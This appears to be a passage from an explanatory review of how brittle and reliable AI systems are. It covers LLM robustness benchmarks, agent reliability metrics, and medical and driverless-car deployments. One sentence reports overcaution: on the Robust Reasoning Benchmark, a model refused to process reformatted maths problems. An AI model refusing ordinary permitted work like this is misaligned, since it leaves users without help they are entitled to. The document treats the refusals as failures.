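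Still, this is the best evidence that newer image models have improved even on kinds of images they have not already seen. Older networks such as ResNets had probably not encountered these distortions either, and they did much worse, especially on mosaics, glitches and lines. This evidence comes from altered photographs, while the experiment without renditions tested a new visual style, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Some glitch art and photo mosaics must exist on the web, so "outside the training data" is a matter of degree.

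### Results for newer multimodal models

Changing a model's design has recently improved robustness less than changing its training data did. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces the transformers in a CLIP-style model with a different kind of network. Its best version averaged 35.2 percent on five ImageNet variants, two points more than the best transformer. These were small research models trained on about 12 million images, so their low scores don't represent the limits of current systems.

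Many newer models combine an image network with a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. LAION-C was also difficult for two such models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that models that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts, screenshots and unusual viewpoints. It also describes tests that change a picture just enough to change the right answer, for example by moving an object to the other side or editing a number in a chart. Models often give the same answer as before.

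Researchers have begun to test more tasks than naming the main object. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) covers classification, answering questions about images, and segmentation (marking the parts of an image that belong to each object). Results can also depend on how a question is worded. CLIP's accuracy already depended on how users phrased the captions, and current tests rarely vary the wording systematically, according to *From Pixels to Prompts*. A model's score on unusual images may therefore partly reflect how the testers phrased their questions.

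## How reliable language models and AI agents are

Researchers know which photographs are in ImageNet, so they can collect others that differ from them. Large language models (LLMs) learn from much of the text on the web, and their developers rarely disclose exactly which text. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a model that fails on a question about Icelandic fishing permits was trained on the subject, or whether a model that answers correctly had already seen the question with its answer.

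Collections of text are also hard to compare. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) note in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that nobody knows the true distribution of text, and that in earlier robustness tests, researchers assumed a shift between two collections without measuring it.

Most testers take a task that a model can do and change something that shouldn't matter. They reword the question, swap the numbers, add an irrelevant detail or run the same task again. With AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking, they can also alter the tools the agents use. These tests show whether success depends on incidental details, but not whether the altered version was outside the training distribution.

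### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum avoided the problem by training models themselves. They used WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned small language models on some of the English prompts and their answers, then tested them on prompts from later months, other kinds of users or other places. Their framework, LENS, covers 192 such shifts between training and test data and 81 trained models.

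For each shift, they also trained a comparison model on prompts like those in the test. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged which of the two models answered better.

| What changed | Similarity of the two sets of prompts (0.96 for random samples) | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Kind of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

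The researchers describe the overall result as a 73 percent average loss, which is the share of comparisons the models lost, not a drop in accuracy. An answer can lose a comparison by being only slightly worse. The effect of time was also much smaller than one would expect from the average. One reason may be that the rival model for a later month was also trained on prompts from earlier months, so the two models had learned from similar data.

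The measured similarity between prompts was a poor predictor of how much worse the models did. Prompts from different kinds of users were more alike than prompts from different months, but the models lost about twice as often when the kind of user changed as when the month did. The study is a useful warning for a company that fine-tunes a small model on its current customers' requests. It is weak evidence about the largest models, whose developers train them on a much wider range of prompts.

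### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. By 2024, many models did well on it, but the problems were public and could have been in their training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

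Most of the models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Across 50 sets of problems, each with one version of every template, the accuracy of one small Google model differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets.

In their most widely quoted result, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered models' performance on math problems by up to 65 percent. In an invented example, a problem about how many loaves a baker sold might mention that six were slightly burnt, and a model might wrongly subtract the six. The researchers suggested that language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data.

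Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all with weights that anyone can download. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change between the original problems and the new versions. There were only 100 original problems, so a model that gets 87 of them right has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, and making 50 versions of each problem doesn't shrink it.

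They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easy numbers, the models would all tend to do worse on the new versions. This weakens the argument that so many models could not all have done worse by chance.

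Długosz and colleagues did not retest OpenAI's models or the irrelevant clauses. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares irrelevant clauses with filler text of the same length. Filler without digits did not measurably lower accuracy, while filler with the same digits lowered it by 5 to 7 points. Clauses that seemed relevant to the problem lowered it by roughly 10 points. The effect is therefore real and not just due to longer questions. But some of these errors may be reasonable interpretations, since a person might also wonder why a maths problem mentions burnt loaves.

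### Altered problems in 2026

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the replacement of numbers and kept the new ones small. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A language model first wrote a formula for the answer, and a program checked that it gave the original result:

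48 + 48/2 = 72

The model then proposed new numbers and the matching changes to the text. With 30 friends and "a fifth as many", the program calculated the new answer from the same formula:

30 + 30/5 = 36

The researchers altered only problems that GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, had solved. They discarded doubtful cases and kept 732 altered problems from GSM8K and 1,597 from MAWPS, a collection of shorter and more regular problems.

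| Model | Original GSM8K | Altered GSM8K | Original MAWPS | Altered MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.2% |

Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, but they measure from 100 percent, and two of the three models scored well below that on the original problems. Comparing each model's scores on the original and altered problems gives drops of 2 to 7 points. That comparison probably understates the effect, because the altered problems were made from ones that GPT-OSS had already solved, which are likely to be easier than average. On MAWPS, all three models did better on the altered problems than on the originals, which shows how much this selection matters. The true drop on GSM8K is probably between the two estimates. Testing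 all three models again on the original versions of the same 732 problems would give a better estimate.

The best models score above 95 percent on GSM8K, so it no longer distinguishes between them, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026). Researchers have therefore altered harder tasks. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes the text of competition maths problems in 13 ways, such as arranging it vertically. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, and two smaller open-weight models lost about half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, largely because it refused to process the altered text. These refusals are failures for the user, but they don't show that the model can't do the maths.

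GPT-5.4 was less robust to typing errors, which lowered its score by an average of 14.7 points when it reasoned before answering, according to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that the slightly older GPT-5.2 predicted the output of short programs with 99 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 19.5 points when the programs' inputs were changed. So a model that handles one kind of change well can still do badly on another.

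### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent that handles refunds can go wrong in more ways than a model solving a maths problem with one right answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

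| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take those actions in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two |
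| Safety | How often the agent follows the rules, and how serious the violations are when it doesn't |

For the consistency of outcomes, p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, and the score for that task is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, because either way its owner knows what to expect. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. Robustness is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, so an agent that drops from 60 to 54 percent scores 0.9.

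Predictability addresses McCarthy's complaint that expert systems didn't recognise their own limitations. After each task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded. Suppose it succeeds at 70 percent of its tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence. Its confidence is right on average, but it gives no help in finding the 30 percent that failed. The combined score penalises this:

1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

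The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This agent scores 0.79. An agent would score 1 if it had full confidence every time it succeeded and no confidence every time it failed.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the combined predictability score. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### Reliability rose less than accuracy

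The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of the instructions, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

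Accuracy rose steadily over the two years on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

The dimensions did not improve equally. Most agents handled tool failures and changed data formats well, though the researchers tested only a limited range of such changes. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different interpretation can lead an agent to run an entirely different search, while in τ-bench it has only a few sensible actions to choose from.

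Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They usually took similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

The agents' average confidence moved closer to their actual accuracy, particularly in Anthropic's models. On GAIA, however, newer models' confidence was no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, and in some models it was worse. On τ-bench this separation improved in newer models, but for most models, trusting only the most confident answers was still no better than picking answers at random. The newest models broke the rules much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

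Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but current agents are far from that. They point out that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness. If an agent always fails at the same tasks, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but if it fails at different tasks each time, someone has to check everything.

A more serious problem is that the consistency score can fall when a model improves. If an old model never solves a task and a new one solves it in three runs out of five, the score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although users are better off with the new model. A flat reliability score therefore doesn't mean that agents still fail as often as they did in 2024. The researchers deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, and the two have to be read together.

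The scores also depend on the setup. The study used one set of supporting software for each benchmark and a language model to judge safety. The researchers switched off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. Even then, some variation remains because of small differences in how busy servers do the arithmetic. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) cites earlier work in which conclusions about mathematical reasoning depended on random seeds, formatting and hardware.

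### Humanity's First Exam

The newest models in the Princeton study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had several successors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), by researchers at Google, tested many of these successors on much simpler tasks. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or colours. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

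The researchers ran each prompt six times and estimated the chance that four runs would all be right. A model that is right in five of the six runs has a one-in-three chance:

(5/6) × (4/5) × (3/4) × (2/3) = 1/3

The score for a family of four prompts is the product of the four prompts' results, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. This is a strict test, since a single mistake in a family's 24 runs lowers its score from 100 to 33 percent.

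| Model | Right on one try | At least one right out of 16 | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 85.7% | 100% | 49.7% |
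| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8 percent on the strict test. Reliability on these simple tasks is improving quickly, at least between some versions. Claude Fable 5.2 made fewer than half as many errors as Fable 5.1 on a single try and scored 24 points higher on the strict test.

The researchers looked for prompts that models got wrong, so these figures do not show how often the models fail in everyday use. Each original prompt had to cause at least one error in a panel of five models from the first half of 2026, and each variation had to do the same in a slightly larger panel. The researchers also wanted failures that would look absurd to a person. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison were not in these panels, because they came out after the researchers had written the prompts. But the researchers used answers from models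 in the comparison when checking the prompts and deciding which to remove.

Four people answered the original prompt in each family without calculators or other tools, and 90.8 percent of their answers were right. The best models therefore did better than a typical person on a single try. The 90.8 percent somewhat overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four people solved. Across all 315 candidate prompts, people were right 80.3 percent of the time. No one tested the same people repeatedly on all four prompts in a family, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8 percent.

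### Errors cluster on certain prompts

If a model were right 98 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right with a probability of:

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72

GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8 percent of single tries and scored 92.4 percent on the strict test, well above the 72 percent expected if its errors were independent. Its errors must therefore be concentrated on a few prompts. If it always failed 11 of the 544 prompts, each in a different family, and always solved the others, it would pass 125 of the 136 families, or 92 percent.

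Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail simple tasks, lack of ability is rarely the cause, since the models solve nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. But solving one prompt in a family doesn't prove that a model can solve the other three. Given four tries at the same prompt, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9 percent chance of being right at least once, almost the same as on a single try, so most of its failures were on prompts it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, by contrast, about half of the shortfall on the strict test came from prompts that a model sometimes got right.

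Errors clustered much less by family, and failing one prompt only slightly raised the chance that a model would fail a similar one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three prompts together caused only 11 failures. This fits the definition of brittleness well, because a small change made most models fail a task that most could otherwise do. It also means a developer can't assume a model is reliable on a task just because it solved three similar examples.

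In about 73 percent of the wrong answers, the model misperceived an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. In another 8 percent, it answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed, which resembles the shortcuts of older networks. A language model assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate, but a second model's classifications largely matched.

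Extra reasoning before answering helped far more with text than with images. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the strict score on maths and symbol tasks from 55.1 to 97.5 percent, but on visual tasks only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. Writing out more steps can't correct a miscount if the model misread the picture at the start. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar theoretical limit, where reasoning helps most when a model is least certain but never reduces the error below a certain floor.

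### Day-long tasks and one-minute mistakes

The same generation of models can do work that takes skilled people days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly in software, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

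Also in November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kelly and colleagues mention a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Part of the explanation is that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time. As a rough illustration, suppose that an agent with a 27-hour horizon is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then:

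0.5^(t/27)

If a model made mistakes at a constant rate and could complete tasks of nearly nine hours 80 percent of the time, it would reach 99 percent only on tasks shorter than about 25 minutes. Real mistakes don't follow this pattern, and an agent that can run its own code often finds and fixes them. Still, a model that usually completes much longer tasks can be too unreliable to leave alone with a one-hour task.

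Task length alone can't explain the failures on Humanity's First Exam. By the same calculation, a one-minute task should go wrong only about once in 2,300 tries, but the top five models failed 2 to 4 percent of the time on prompts that typically took people about a minute. Part of the gap is due to the choice of prompts, but the time a person needs is also a poor measure of difficulty for a model. People and models tended to do badly in different categories of the exam. People made few mistakes counting objects and many in logical deduction, while models did the reverse.

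Mathematical research also tolerates failure in a way that most jobs don't. Suppose a model finds a proof in only 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

A computer can discard the 95 or so failures at little cost. Now suppose that another model is right 98 percent of the time on a simple task and has to do it 100 times without a mistake. With independent errors, its chance is:

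0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Whether 98 percent is good enough therefore depends on who or what checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person could review the code before using it. When an agent issues refunds on its own, no one reviews them first, and the customer may be the first to notice an error.

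## Deep learning in hospitals, on roads and in robots

A missed cancer or a car collision can do irreversible harm, whereas a mathematician can discard a failed proof. Medicine and driving therefore show the practical consequences of brittleness. Both fields have been trying deep learning since the mid-2010s, with very mixed results. Robots that handle objects are at an earlier stage, and much of the evidence comes from simulations.

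### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They kept X-rays from a third, in Indiana, for external testing. The three collections contained 158,323 images.

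The researchers measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A model trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

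Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 percent of NIH's, so a model could do well just by recognising the hospital. About 91 percent of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the others came from NIH. If a model ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient and ignores the lungs, its AUC is the average of these two shares:

(0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86

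The researchers got 0.861 when they tried this on their test set. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One of its clues was the label in the image that marks the patient's left or right side.

To check whether the pneumonia model was using this shortcut, they built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two systems. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one system, the model scored higher on its own test but not in Indiana.

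The outside test in Indiana showed that the original model was never as good at detecting pneumonia as its AUC of 0.931 suggested. Its AUC of 0.815 there was no lower than its AUC on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone (0.805) or on NIH's alone (0.733), so the drop from 0.931 doesn't mean the model got worse at a new hospital. The comparison is rough, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the three collections got their labels in different ways.

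A model can also do worse on different data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which extended almost a year later into the pandemic.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

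Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's deep learning system could detect this damage with more than 90 percent accuracy and, in principle, return a result in ten minutes.

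Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used a deep learning system in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The system rejected images below a certain quality, and nurses often had to take photographs in poor light. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one clinic screened only ten patients in two hours.

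Unlike the expert systems McCarthy criticised, Google's system could detect one of its limitations. It rejected blurred images, which is safer than guessing what they show, but each rejection created work for someone else. Google changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed the rejected images before asking any patient to travel, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

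In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system caught 91.4 percent of patients with sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity), while the specialists who checked every image as a precaution caught 84.8 percent. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of patients without the disease (their specificity). The network worked well on Thai patients, so the trouble in the clinics came mostly from lighting, internet connections and procedures.

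### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a medical records software company, offered a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

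The AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18 percent of hospitalisations but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, because just 7 percent of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and not treated with antibiotics in time.

Part of the gap came from different definitions. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could seem to predict sepsis when its output reflected the doctor's suspicion.

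Neither version of Epic's model is a deep network, although critics of deep learning sometimes cite this case. The first was a logistic regression, a much older statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The second, released in 2022, uses a large set of decision trees. The case is evidence that any model that learns from data can perform worse than expected in a new setting.

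*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one in all four systems. But when the researchers set it to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold that caught 60 percent was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many more cases or raised far more alarms.

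### Randomised evidence from breast screening

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that deep learning can work in medicine. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images, two read the high-risk ones, and the program marked suspicious areas for them.

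An early analysis found that this cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

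| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12 percent reduction. The trial wasn't precise enough to show that. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. What the trial did show is that AI was not worse by more than the 20 percent margin the researchers had set in advance, with far less work for radiologists.

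The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. The gap is probably there because some of the extra cancers grew too slowly to have otherwise appeared within two years. A few might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up should help to settle this.

The program had learned from more than 200,000 examinations in over ten countries. But the trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

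### Breast screening in other clinics

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Google's system caught 54.1 percent of cancers on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist. These figures are lower than in MASAI partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave missed cancers more time to appear. When the system then ran in the background on live images at 12 sites, the researchers found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold, the score above which the system flags an image.

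An AI program's performance can also depend on the imaging device. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found large differences when they used the same commercial program with three devices in one Swiss screening programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pooled earlier studies and got an average AUC of about 0.89, but estimated that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A clinic can't know where in that range a program's AUC will fall without testing the program on its own patients.

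The benefit also depends on how a clinic uses the program. Roy, Sossavi and Molière concluded in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that using AI to sort images, as in MASAI, consistently halves radiologists' workload. Replacing the second radiologist with AI may save less work, because someone has to settle disagreements between the program and the remaining radiologist.

Some clinics in the United States and Hungary already use AI for breast screening, as does the public programme in the Danish capital region. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that, with AI, the Danish programme found one more cancer per 1,000 women and recalled about a fifth fewer women for further tests. In November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's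 *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will test AI in a second large health system, after Sweden's.

### Rare events on the road

Most driving is easy, and a car that handles ordinary traffic perfectly can still be dangerous if it fails in rare situations. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a company's driverless cars had the same rate, the chance that they would cover m miles without one would be:

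e^(−1.2 × m / 100,000,000)

If a company's cars had fatal accidents at the same rate as human drivers, the probability of having none in 250 million miles would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. The cars would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal accident before the company could say, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was lower than that of human drivers. If the company then changed the software or the roads it covers, the old miles might no longer count as evidence.

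Rare events are also hard to learn from because there are few examples of them. A fleet of self-driving cars might record millions of ordinary lane changes for every pedestrian whom another vehicle throws in front of one of its cars.

That situation arose in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers who investigated for Cruise found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the car's side, and the car was designed to pull over after such a collision.

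Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. The car, like MYCIN in the cholera case, followed a normally good procedure in a situation where it did harm. It misjudged the impact and then carried out a fixed response, so we can't attribute the mistake to deep learning alone.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, too few for one terrible accident to show whether they were more dangerous than human drivers. But the accident and the company's response destroyed the trust it needed to operate.

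### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has driven much further. Its researchers compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The first figure has a wide margin of error because there were so few serious crashes, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

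Waymo employees did this research, and the result depends on their estimate of the human crash rate, which is hard to measure partly because many people don't report minor accidents to the police. In a partly independent check, the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with its own data on human drivers. It found two injury claims, when human drivers would have had about 26. Waymo employees also worked on that study, but insurance claims don't depend on police reports. American companies must also report crashes of driverless cars to the federal regulator, which publishes the reports, so outsiders can count the crashes themselves.

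There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the streets they cover. These figures provide little evidence about safety on freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public only in November 2025, and the cars had driven too few miles to establish the rate of fatal accidents.

A low crash rate does not mean that the cars aren't brittle. Waymo's recalls, which usually consist of a software update, show a series of failures in unusual conditions:

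- In May 2025 it announced a recall of about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed.
- In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars because they could pass stopped school buses illegally. Schools in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 cases, some of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it.
- In 2026 it recalled almost 3,800 cars over the San Antonio flood and then nearly 3,900 over the freeway construction zones.

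People also drive into floodwater and pass stopped school buses, but each driver's mistake affects one car. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so they are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, though one correction can also reach them all.

### Operating limits

Waymo makes unfamiliar situations less common by limiting where and when its cars drive. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. The cars stay within areas that Waymo has mapped in detail, so the software has the positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in advance. Waymo can suspend service in bad weather. When the software has no clear course of action, it can send a request to a remote worker, who gives advice while the software continues to control the steering and brakes.

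These limits keep the difference between the old and new data small, and that difference is one term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound on the error after a shift. They don't make the network better at handling data that are different. A flood or a construction zone can appear inside the mapped area overnight, and the map may then be wrong. Expanding the limits also brings new kinds of cases, and the construction zone failures came within months of Waymo opening freeway rides to the public.

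A small remote team can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they handled thousands of them. But some first sent a confirmation request to a remote worker, and so many requests arrived at once that responses were slow. Cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

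### Predicting what other road users will do

A driverless car has to predict where other road users will be in a few seconds. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, measured how well such predictions work in unfamiliar scenes. They took about 45,000 recorded scenes from a published Waymo dataset and split them in several ways. For each split, they trained five models on one part and tested them on a different kind of scene. The models predicted six possible paths for each road user. The position error is the distance between the true final position and the closest of the six predictions. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which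 a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's real path.

| Test scenes | Average change in position error | Average change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection (no shift) | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Crowded scenes, with irrelevant road users removed | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Scenes with the greatest safety risks | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

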